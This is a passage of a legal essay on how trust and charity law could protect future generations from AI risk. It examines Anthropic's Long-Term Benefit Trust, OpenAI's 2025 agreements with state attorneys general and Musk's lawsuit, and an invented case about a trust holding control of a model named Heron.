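| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

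In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, a number set to rise to three. It now has that majority, and its share has no expiry date. The founders' share lapses if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. Until then, the founders decide almost everything else that goes to a stockholder vote. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders.

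The trust has a board majority only when all its seats are filled. In early October one of its four seats was empty because a director had resigned in May. That left three directors in the trust's seats and three others, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie. The trustees had lost their majority because they had not found a replacement.

Because a single body, the trust, elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

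### Could the stockholders overrule the trust?

Critics raised this worry long before the public offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that, under the 2023 terms, the company and stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough could enforce the trust. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

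Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages in their 2023 accounts of the trust. The percentages determine how easily investors could take away the trustees' powers. If three investors owned 70% of the votes and the threshold was two thirds, they could do it on their own. If the threshold was 90%, they would have to persuade many other shareholders, who might disagree. Even without a vote, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid using them.

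Anthropic gave its reasons for the design in 2023. Normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so directors have good reason to put profit first even when that harms the public. The trust was meant to give most of the directors someone besides stockholders to answer to, mainly over extreme events such as a catastrophic misuse of AI. But nobody had tried this structure before, so Anthropic wanted a way to fix it if it went wrong. The majority needed to overrule the trustees would rise as their power grew, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

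Some way of overruling the trustees is sensible. They choose their own successors, so a group that became incompetent or fell under somebody's influence could otherwise stay in charge indefinitely. But Anthropic gave this power to the people who would lose money whenever the trustees put safety before profit.

The 2026 disclosures answered part of the criticism. In the certificate as it stood in early October, loops found no way for stockholders to remove the trust's special share without the trust's consent, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Later that month, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the new filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree. Amazon and Google, the main examples of business partners, hold shares that generally have no vote.

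Outside investors therefore threaten the trust less than critics feared, but insiders may threaten it more. The founders and employees may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, and each founder has promised to give away 80% of their shares. But they also run the company that the trust is supposed to check, and they would still have a lot of money at stake. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, each founder's roughly 240 million shares would be worth about $21 billion, so a founder who kept the promise would still have about $4 billion.

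### Nobody has a claim

The trust's purpose refers to humanity, but no person is a beneficiary. People harmed by an AI system, whether today or in 2060, could not sue the trustees for neglecting them, and a guardian ad litem would have no right to assert on their behalf. The Attorney General would also have no obvious role, because Delaware's statute covers purposes that are not charitable.

The public cannot sue the directors either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public benefit. Under Delaware's corporation law, these directors owe no duty to anyone merely because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance these aims.

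Going public made that lawsuit much cheaper to bring. If a company is unlisted, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of its shares, which at Anthropic's expected valuation would have cost about $30 billion. If it is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A group of campaigners could raise that, but they would probably struggle to win. If the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision, they would be in breach only if nobody of sound judgment could have approved it. English judges apply a test close to this when trustees ask them to bless a decision, and the unborn beneficiaries in *Sofer* lost everything under it.

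The people who can sue the trustees have their own interests too. Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release the life-extending system from the earlier examples, which has a 2% risk of killing everyone, and the board agrees. The trustees do nothing. Under the 2023 terms, the company could sue them for neglecting their purpose, but its board has just approved the release. Long-standing stockholders could also sue, and some might, since the system could kill them too. But many may believe a more optimistic report, and all the stockholders would profit if that report were right.

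If the trustees instead threatened to replace all four of their directors, the company and its stockholders would have a motive and a right to sue. They could argue that the trustees had ignored the stockholders' financial interests, which the trustees must balance against other interests. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore likely to restrain cautious trustees more than careless ones.

No trustee is specifically responsible for speaking for people not yet born. Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist, mentioned being a grandfather when he explained why he joined, and he may well think about the long term more than most. But his duty is to the trust's whole purpose, which includes today's customers and investors. Like a protector who owes duties to everyone, he could in good faith put today's 80-year-olds ahead of future generations.

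The company also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, according to experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic's public benefit report (2026) measures the company's progress towards five goals and closes with commentary from the trust. The goals include solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. None is specifically about later generations, although solving the safety problems would help those generations too.

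Future people have no claims under the trust, so a judgment about it cannot take any away. But having no claims puts them at a disadvantage when somebody wants to change the trust. Anna Hatch could not alter her trust until a guardian had agreed on behalf of her unborn heirs. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule a trust meant to protect humanity without asking anyone to speak for future people.

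### Naming an enforcer for future generations

Delaware law seems to allow Anthropic to add an enforcer for people born after 2050, since the deed can name anyone in that role. The simplest amendment would let the enforcer sue the trustees for failing to carry out the existing purpose. This would achieve little, because the trustees could reply that they had considered future people but weighed their interests differently, and a judge would rarely find that unreasonable.

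She would need a duty that a court could check more easily. For example:

> The trustees shall not elect or keep in office any director who does not agree in writing to oppose the release of a system until independent experts have put its risk of causing human extinction below 1%.

If the trustees elected a director who refused to sign, the enforcer could ask a court to order them to replace him, and the judge would not have to decide how much a life in 2060 is worth. But the clause binds only the trustees, so it could not stop managers from releasing a system without asking the board. The trustees could remove a director who broke his promise, but that would not recall a model whose weights were already public.

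A similar limit could prevent a release only if Anthropic put it in its certificate of incorporation, which binds the company itself. The certificate could require thirty days' notice to the enforcer before a release, and let her ask a court to stop it if the experts had not reported or had found the risk too high. The founders' 50.1% vote would provide much of the support needed to pass this change, so it could strengthen the trust even though it looks like a threat to it.

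Neither the company nor the trustees should choose her. A court could pick her from candidates nominated by scientific academies, for a single ten-year term, and only a court should be able to remove her. Morris's worry that an enforcer may do nothing, or side with the trustee, would still apply. As with a protector, it would help if she had to publish her reasons and a named outsider could go to court. Low asks why the enforcer shouldn't simply be made the trustee. There is a better answer here than in most private trusts, because the trustees have to balance everyone's interests, whereas she would argue for one group that might otherwise be forgotten.

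**Information.** She could not rely on the trustees' right to request information, since they might never ask about a failed safety test. The company should have to send her its test results when it sends them to its own directors, and let her experts run further tests. She and her experts would then learn about weaknesses that criminals or foreign governments would like to exploit, so she would need secure premises and carefully vetted staff. Customers' records could stay private unless they were essential to a test.

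The founders and employees should not be able to abolish her post by overruling the trust. Requiring her consent to any change would protect the post, but might also preserve a bad design for a century. A better rule might be to let a court approve a change only if it would benefit the people she represents, an idea borrowed from England's 1958 Act. Someone else would have to argue for them in court, because she would have an interest in keeping her job.

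The office would be cheap by Anthropic's standards. Ten technical staff might cost $10 million a year, outside testing $6 million and lawyers $4 million, for a total of $20 million. These figures are invented but plausible. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it took in that much roughly every three hours. The company should not pay her year by year, because it could then cut her budget after an unwelcome objection. A $500 million endowment that spent 4% a year would cover the cost. Anthropic has already put about 5% of its shares into a separate fund for the public benefit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that fund would be worth about $75 billion, and the endowment would take less than 1% of it.

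Delaying a new system would cost far more than the office itself. If the system would raise revenue by a tenth, each month of delay would cost Anthropic about $560 million in sales. Patients and other customers would also wait longer for any benefits. Those losses would be worth accepting to avoid a 2% risk of extinction, but not if the enforcer had misread a test.

Competitors are a harder problem. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, because most of the measures it supports would work only if the whole industry adopted them. If another company was about to release a similarly dangerous system, stopping Anthropic would do little for people born in 2060, and might hurt them if Anthropic's system was safer. An enforcer who took her duty to them seriously might then have to allow a release she would have opposed if every developer had an enforcer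 like her.

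## OpenAI: who may sue on behalf of humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit still controls the business that sells ChatGPT. Because the nonprofit is a charity, its directors, unlike the trustees of Anthropic's purpose trust, answer to public officials who can take them to court.

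In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI in return for promises about safety and control. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had already sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose years before. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue.

### Why the public usually cannot sue a charity

Suppose a charity receives $10 million for research into childhood cancer and spends it on a conference centre. Thousands of children might have benefited from the research, but no child can show that it would have helped her. If all of them could sue, along with everyone else who disapproved, the charity might spend the rest of its money defending lawsuits. The law usually gives the claim to the attorney general, who sues on behalf of the public.

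Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case. That year, the California Supreme Court let a minority of an osteopathic college's trustees sue after the majority decided to turn it into a conventional medical school, partly because relying on the attorney general alone had proved impractical. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public, but a charity has only a few trustees, and they are already responsible for its affairs.

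For a similar reason, a charity's directors can sue. In 2023 the same court held that a director who sues and then loses her seat on the board can continue the case.

Donors traditionally had no more right to sue than strangers did, but this has been changing. In 2005, a California court let a foundation enforce the terms of its gift to UCLA. The foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, and UCLA had failed to hire anyone qualified for it. The American Law Institute's 1959 summary of trust law excluded donors from the people who can enforce a charitable trust, but the 2012 edition includes them.

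Courts also allow suits by people with a special interest in the charity, meaning a stake that the general public does not share. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), a court in Washington, D.C. let poor elderly women challenge the closure of a free home where they might have qualified for a place. It did so partly because the group was small and clearly defined, neither of which is true of everyone born after 2050.

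Finally, a private person, called a relator, can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the public's name. In California, the relator pays for the case, and the attorney general can take it over or end it at any time. This is the most promising existing route for somebody who wants to speak for future generations, because a relator does not need a personal stake. But the attorney general can refuse permission.

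### The 2025 agreements

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business in October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes her as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". Her office hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the plan. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation.

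The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, most of which match Delaware's. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

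These powers are substantial. The committee can veto individual releases, which Anthropic's trustees have no direct power to stop. But only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. The others may serve on both boards if they take annual training on their separate duties, so they may be supervising their own decisions.

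California also obtained a continuing role for its attorney general. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the nonprofit's rights over the company, including its right to appoint directors
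- a move of either headquarters out of California

He can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI does not need his consent, so if he objects he must go to court or persuade OpenAI to reconsider. A San Francisco court decides disputes about the agreement itself, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Neither document appoints anyone to represent future generations. According to the Californian one, the nonprofit's directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries", which could include people not yet born, but its terms apply only to the attorney general and OpenAI. That wording would make it difficult for a lawyer to argue that the public can enforce promises made for its benefit. If the safety committee ignored a failed test, a member of the public could write to the attorney general and hope that he acted. OpenAI must publish its Charter, which describes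 the principles it will follow, and report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards its mission.

Before the deal, critics had to rely on persuasion. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The campaign group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business (*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*). Some experts and advocates were still worried after the deal (CalMatters, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025), but their concerns gave them no right to appeal.

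### Musk's claim

Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018, so he could not sue as a director. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims he brought on behalf of the nonprofit because he had no standing to seek remedies for it, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2026). His remaining basis for suing was his donations of about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent.

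In OpenAI (2025), a motion to end the case before trial, the defendants argued that donors have no standing to sue in California. They also argued that the money was no longer Musk's when it reached OpenAI, because he had paid it through another nonprofit and through donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend later which charities should receive the money. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She reasoned on the second that barring everyone who gives through an intermediary from suing would weaken enforcement of many charitable trusts.

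Musk still had to show that his gifts had created a trust. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and its technology would be open source. OpenAI denied that he had attached any conditions, and the judge left the dispute for trial.

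Musk sued as a donor to enforce the conditions he said he had chosen in 2015, which might not have suited future generations. Someone representing people born in 2060 might well have supported him on nonprofit control but might have opposed him on open source, since a developer cannot take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them. Musk also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, so he had a commercial reason to want OpenAI weakened.

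Whatever his motives, the lawsuit was of some use to the public. It revealed private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". The attorneys general had conducted their reviews largely in private. The lawsuit may also have influenced their negotiations. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she was inclined to stop OpenAI's business from leaving the nonprofit's control if Musk's donations had created a trust (Fortune (2025)). Two months later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Pressure from the attorneys general is the simpler explanation, but the judge's remark probably made the original plan look riskier.

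### The verdict

Fortune (2026) reported that only two of Musk's 26 claims remained by the trial in spring 2026: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted the court to order payment of up to $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, from their posts.

On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains that the verdict form required jurors who reached this conclusion to skip the remaining questions. They therefore never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it.

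Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*), and by 26 May his lawyers were preparing to do so (Swift (2026), *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge suggested this would make an appeal difficult because "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*).

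### When the three years began

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed in August 2024. He was therefore in time only if he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 2021.

OpenAI pointed to the draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, and to its announcement of the subsidiary in March 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until 2023, or at least that he did not know of it until then. That year, Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

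The jury's answer is easy to defend, since Musk had plenty of warning. But a charity that changes gradually is hard to hold to its purpose. A lawsuit might have seemed premature in 2019, because OpenAI had capped investors' returns and promised that the subsidiary would put the mission ahead of those returns. OpenAI also moved substantially all of the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into the subsidiary, and the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this. It was too late for Musk to sue by the time the change was obvious to everyone.

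### Time limits and future interests

English trust law is more generous to beneficiaries who are not yet entitled to the trust property. Under section 21(3) of the Limitation Act 1980, a beneficiary normally has six years to sue a trustee for breach of trust. For a beneficiary with a future interest, the six years start only when that interest falls into possession, meaning that she is now entitled to the property. Some claims, such as those for a trustee's fraud, have no time limit.

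Suppose the trustees of Helen's £10 million fund buy the wasting asset in 2026, and she dies in 2046, leaving a granddaughter born in 2040. The granddaughter's time to sue starts running in 2046. Because she is a child, another section of the Act gives her until six years after her eighteenth birthday. The table compares her position with Helen's, if the trustees had instead wrongly given Helen too little income, and with the positions of two people who might complain about OpenAI.

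| Who is complaining | When time starts | Last year to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Helen, about her income in 2026 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Her granddaughter, about the wasting asset | Helen's death in 2046 | 2064 |
| Musk, about OpenAI's change of course | When he knew or should have known of the breach | 2024 at the latest, on the jury's finding |
| Someone born in 2060, about the same change | Never, because she has no claim | None |

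The granddaughter can sue 38 years after the purchase, because the law does not blame her for failing to act before she was born.

A similar rule for charities would not help someone born in 2060. It postpones the deadline for suing until a person becomes entitled to the property, and nobody ever becomes entitled to a share of OpenAI. Like members of the public today, she will be unable to sue. No limitation period ever started for future generations, so none expired for them in 2021 or 2024.

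For people not yet born, the deadline that matters is the attorney general's. In *Attorney-General v Cocke* (1988), an English judge held that the statutory six-year limit does not apply when the Attorney General sues over a charity, because a charity has no beneficiaries of the kind the statute describes. An English Attorney General could therefore, in principle, sue in 2060 over something a charity did in 2026, though a court might refuse a remedy after such a delay. California gives its attorney general ten years. If time ran from the creation of OpenAI's subsidiary in March 2019, California's attorney general would have until March 2029 to sue over it. Musk's defeat does not bind him, because he was not a party to the case. But he has promised not to object to the 2025 restructuring, as long as the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete.

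A legislature could suspend the time limit on future generations' claims until somebody independent is available to bring them, but this would be hard on investors. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) reports that Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and few companies would make such an investment if a court could undo it in 2060. The legislature could compromise by letting late claims change only what the charity does next. A court in 2060 could then order OpenAI's directors to return to the mission, but could not take back profits that investors had received decades earlier.

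### The attorney general as a voice for the unborn

Murray and Andhov think Musk's case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. The attorneys general achieved more than Musk, who won no order in nearly two years. After about a year, they had kept the nonprofit in control and secured a commitment that its existing safety committee would keep the power to stop a release.

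Unlike most private plaintiffs, an attorney general does not have to show that a charity's conduct has injured him. California's attorney general can also demand documents from a charity and question its officers under oath without first filing a lawsuit. A guardian for future generations, by contrast, would have to persuade a judge that her clients had a claim before she could see any safety test results.

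But Bonta and Jennings are both elected, and nobody born in 2060 or living outside their states can vote for them, although the mission covers the whole world. Bonta made his agreement on behalf of the people of California. Its introduction mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created there, and its first term keeps both headquarters in the state. He had a good legal reason to want that term, because his powers might be weaker over a charity that had moved away. Still, most of humanity has no interest in where OpenAI has its offices, and an attorney general who wants to keep a large employer may be slow to take it to court.

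State charity offices also have many other charities to supervise, and few of their lawyers are trained to judge whether an AI system is safe. Outside experts can help, but OpenAI has to pay for California's experts only when they review one of the four changes that require notice, which do not include the release of a dangerous system.

Suppose OpenAI wants to release the life-extending system from the earlier examples, which has a 2% risk of killing everyone. The safety committee could stop the release, and could not approve it merely because it would be profitable. But the committee might approve it by relying on a more optimistic report, or by deciding that today's 80-year-olds, who are also part of humanity, have the most to gain. OpenAI would not have to warn the attorney general, who might first hear of the plan at a quarterly meeting after the release. If he found out in time, he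 would have to persuade a judge that the directors had broken their duty to the mission, and they could say they had considered everyone.

The attorney general might also decide to do nothing. This discretion is useful because an official who had to pursue every complaint would spend most of his time on weak ones. But nobody can ordinarily make him sue, and he does not have to explain why he hasn't. If he ignores a complaint from a living donor such as Musk, the donor may be able to bring his own case. Future generations have no alternative unless the attorney general allows a relator to act for them.

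A sensible first reform would be to change how the attorney general handles requests for permission to sue. A legislature could require the attorney general to answer within thirty days when a qualified person asks to sue for future generations, and to publish reasons for any refusal. A judge could overturn a refusal that was unreasonable or influenced by a conflict of interest. The attorney general could still block hopeless cases, but could no longer block a case by ignoring the request.

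The relator would also need money and access to the evidence. Musk could pay for nearly two years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft out of his own fortune. Few people who wanted to represent the unborn could do that, and a donor who paid might expect a say in the case. The charity could instead pay a fixed sum into court once a judge found that the relator had an arguable case.

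## A guardian for future generations sues an AI steward: where the comparison with a trust fails

In January 2027 the owners of a British AI developer transfer control of its most capable model, Heron, to a trust company. The one-page deed says the trust company holds that control "for all persons living or to be born". That autumn the trust company announces that it will publish Heron's weights on 1 December. Publication is irreversible and will let any hospital or laboratory in the world run the model free of charge. A judge appoints a guardian for everyone not yet born, and the guardian asks the court to stop the publication.

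The case is invented, but a well-meaning founder might easily write such a deed. The guardian seems better placed than anyone who wants to sue Anthropic or OpenAI on behalf of future generations, because this deed names her clients. She also wants one simple order, whereas the plaintiffs in *Juliana* wanted a national plan. Her first problem is that an English court would probably decide that the deed did not create the trust it describes.

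### Too many beneficiaries

In 1941 Bertram Baden set up a fund for the staff of Matthew Hall & Co. and their relatives and dependants, and left his trustees to decide who received what. After he died, his executors claimed the money, arguing that the deed was void. In *McPhail v Doulton, sub nom Re Baden's Deed Trusts (No 1)* (1970), the House of Lords held that the deed created a trust and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the trust was valid. The test for validity, as Brown and Pawlowski explain in *Re-thinking administrative unworkability in discretionary trusts*, is whether one can say of any given person whether they are in the class of beneficiaries.

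The Heron deed passes this test more easily than Baden's did, because everybody who could ever ask is in the class. But Lord Wilberforce added that a private trust may also fail if its class is so "hopelessly wide" that nobody could administer the trust, giving the example of all the residents of Greater London. A later judge thought the same of a trust for everyone in the world except an excluded class.

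A court first applied the rule in 1986. West Yorkshire's county council, facing abolition, had tried to set up a trust for any or all of the county's inhabitants. Lord Justice Lloyd was willing to assume that the class was clearly defined, but held that a trust with 2.5 million potential beneficiaries was "quite simply unworkable". Heron's class is more than 3,000 times as large, not counting the unborn.

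The usual reason for the rule is that trustees who choose among beneficiaries must first survey the whole range of them, and a court must be able to do so if the trustees fail. Brown and Pawlowski think modern technology has weakened this reason. If a rock star left £10 million to his two million Twitter fans, the trustees could advertise online and let software handle the payments. They would strike down a trust only if running it would cost a disproportionate amount, usually more than half the fund. Heron would do badly even on their test. If the company sold control of the model for £80 billion and shared the money among the eight billion people now living, each would receive £10, and finding and paying many of them would cost more than £5. Nobody could calculate the shares of the unborn, because nobody knows how many there will be.

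The guardian's best reply is that the company has nothing to share out. Wilde, in *Three Certainties Required to Declare a Trust*, suggests that the real difficulty with huge classes may be uncertainty about how to divide the property. A decision to publish weights affects the whole class at once, so the company does not have to choose between beneficiaries. Lord Wilberforce also thought that a court could carry out a neglected trust in several ways, one of which relies on representatives of the beneficiaries (*McPhail v Doulton (on appeal from In re Baden's Deed Trusts)* quotes part of the passage), and a judge might give the guardian that role. This argument is reasonable, but it weakens once the company sells access to Heron and has to decide who gets the money.

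The drafter of the deed could have avoided the problem by saying that the company "may" use Heron for everyone's benefit. That wording would create a mere power, and *Certainty of Objects of Trusts and Powers* (2000) confirms that the rule about unworkable classes does not apply to mere powers. But a mere power obliges the company to do very little, so the guardian could complain only if the company abused it.

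### Saved as a charity

Judges prefer to uphold a gift if they can. In *Gibbs v Harding & Ors* (2007), Sister Joseph Harding had left her whole estate, nearly £870,000, to a Catholic diocese to hold in trust for the Black community of four London boroughs. Everyone in the case agreed that the class was too large for a private trust, but Mr Justice Lewison, in the High Court, upheld the gift as a charitable one. When someone leaves money to the inhabitants of a place without stating a purpose, English courts assume that the giver meant charitable purposes only. An earlier court had even upheld a gift to "my country England".

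A judge could extend this rule from England to humanity, though each gift Lewison listed was for people in a particular place. The purposes would also have to be exclusively charitable. The West Yorkshire trust failed on this point too, because the council wanted to spend some of the money on publicity about the effects of its own abolition. If Heron's developer has ordinary investors who share its profits, the company's lawyers could make a similar objection.

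Saving the deed as a charitable trust would also leave the guardian with no clients. Once Sister Joseph's gift was charitable, nobody in the four boroughs owned any part of it, and a statute then in force removed the reference to colour, so the terms no longer mentioned the class she had chosen. Likewise, no unborn person would have an interest in Heron. The Attorney General could enforce the charity, and the guardian would need permission to act in his place. If the judge instead treated the deed as a trust for a non-charitable purpose, it would probably be void under English law. Under a foreign law that allows such trusts, an enforcer would sue instead of a guardian.

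The best repair within existing law is to set Heron up openly as a charity and make the guardian one of its trustees, because a trustee can take the others to court. But she would then owe her duties to the whole charity and might have to put today's patients first. A short statute could do better by declaring that a trust over an AI system is valid however many people it is for, that nobody may claim a share of the property, and that a court-appointed guardian may enforce it on behalf of people not yet born. Most of the reason for the rule about size would then disappear, because there would be no shares to calculate.

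### How long the trust could last

If the deed survived as a private trust, it would still exclude most future generations. English law limits how far ahead a settlor can dictate who receives property. As a general rule, an interest under a new trust is valid only if it arises within 125 years, according to *The rule against perpetual trusts*, which gives the example of a gift to a firstborn child, then to that child's firstborn, and so on. Anyone born after January 2152 would therefore have no interest in Heron. At roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year, the guardian would represent about 16 billion people. Non-charitable purpose trusts, where English law allows them at all, usually have to end within 21 years unless the deed ties them to somebody's lifetime.

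Charities may last forever. In 2024, a Jersey court considered this difference between charitable and non-charitable trusts in a dispute over Constantin Mattas's bequest to the Greek state. Appleby's *Beware* reports that, under the English rules, the trust's indefinite length would have invalidated it only if it was not charitable.

A legislature can also abolish the limit for private trusts. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) counted at least seventeen American jurisdictions that had done so to allow perpetual or near-perpetual trusts. The main cause was a federal tax on wealth that skips a generation, not concern for people in the distant future. Legislatures willing to do this for family tax planning could presumably do it for an AI trust. But an instruction written in 2027 may make little sense in 2227, so the statute should also let a court revise the terms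 every 25 years after hearing the guardian.

### Would anyone be worse off?

The company next argues, without relying on trust law, that free access to Heron will change where people study and work, and therefore whom they meet and when they have children. The British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in the 1970s that changes like these determine who exists. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who had conceived a month later would have had a different child.

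Suppose Ruth is born in 2090 and at forty falls ill with a virus that someone designed using Heron's published weights. If the company had not published them, her parents would probably never have met, and she would not exist. So unless her life is so bad that she would rather not have had it, the publication has not made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

In a published exchange, the American law professor Anthony D'Amato used the non-identity problem to argue against Brown Weiss's planetary trust. *Do we owe a Duty to Future Generations to Preserve the Global Environment?* (D'Amato, 1990) uses chaos theory to extend the argument from large environmental policies to small ones, since small changes eventually have large effects. D'Amato accepted that a government should reject a policy that is immoral for some other reason. But he argued that a policy justified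 only by its benefit to future people "destroys the very persons you claim to protect".

"Destroys" seems too strong, since preventing a person's parents from meeting does not kill her. D'Amato also thought people had a duty to protect nature, which came from our relationship with nature itself. But his argument still weakens the guardian's case, because the guardian cannot say that an injunction would help Ruth.

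Brown Weiss answered D'Amato in *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* (1990), observing that virtually every decision by a government or business affects who is born. Both she and another critic, Lothar Gündling, replied that the rights belong to generations as groups, so it matters less who the members are. D'Amato asked whether a group really survives if all its members are replaced. Trust lawyers are used to groups whose members change. Baden's fund was still for the staff of Matthew Hall as people joined and left. The harder part of D'Amato's objection is that a group right does not explain what the group of 2090 has lost if each of its members is glad to be alive.

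Another reply relies on duties that no particular person has a right to enforce, which the legal theorists John Austin and Hans Kelsen both allowed for. Brown Weiss, in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"*, accepts that one could speak of obligations to future generations without speaking of rights. But she objects in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008) that people who have only obligations may act out of noblesse oblige, whereas rights would make them look at a decision from future generations' side. A practical objection is that such a duty, like the duty in a purpose trust, has no right-holder, so somebody would still have to appoint an enforcer.

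Parfit's answer was to compare outcomes instead of individuals. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have lived. That is a good reason for Parliament to restrict the publication of dangerous weights, but a judge hearing a claim on Ruth's behalf will want to know what she has lost.

One can also argue that the company wronged Ruth without making her worse off. If everyone is entitled to a minimum that includes not living among man-made plagues, the company denied her that minimum, even though she owes her existence to the company. Critics find it odd that she could complain about the act that led to her birth, but the same oddity arises in ordinary family trusts, and the courts ignore it.

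### A gift to whoever is born

If Helen's trustees buy the wasting asset, she will have an extra £500,000 in the first year. She might use it to help her son buy a house in another city, where he meets a different woman. The granddaughter who later sues over the lost capital may therefore owe her existence to the purchase she is complaining about. A judge would be very unlikely to dismiss her claim for that reason. The deed gives the capital to whoever turns out to be Helen's grandchild, so the court measures the loss by comparing the fund with what it ought to contain, without asking whether the granddaughter would have been better off never having been born.

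Naterstad, Petith and colleagues, in *A Battle For, Against or With the Future*, discuss whether future rights-holders should be groups, individuals or types. A trust for grandchildren defines its beneficiaries by type, meaning by a description that different people could fit. Brown Weiss wrote similarly in 1997 that the members of a future generation acquire individual rights once they are alive.

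The guardian can use this reasoning, but only for the trust property, which is the company's control of Heron, including the ability to refuse a dangerous request or switch the model off. Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control. She could argue that whoever is alive in 2090 was entitled to inherit it, just as Helen's grandchildren are entitled to the capital. She would not have to show that anyone's life had become worse. The company would reply that later generations will still have the model because copies will exist in 2090, much as they can enjoy a private park after its owner opens it to the public. A judge could accept either argument, because the deed leaves unclear whether "control" matters for its own sake or only as a means of giving people the use of Heron.

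The deed could have settled this in one sentence:

> The company shall preserve, for whoever is alive at any later time, the ability to withdraw Heron from use.

A judge could apply that clause without asking who would have been born otherwise. But the clause would not give Ruth a claim for her illness, because her health was never trust property. A statute could go further by creating duties to whoever is alive at a later date and barring a defendant from relying on the fact that its conduct affected who was born.

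### What should the guardian ask for?

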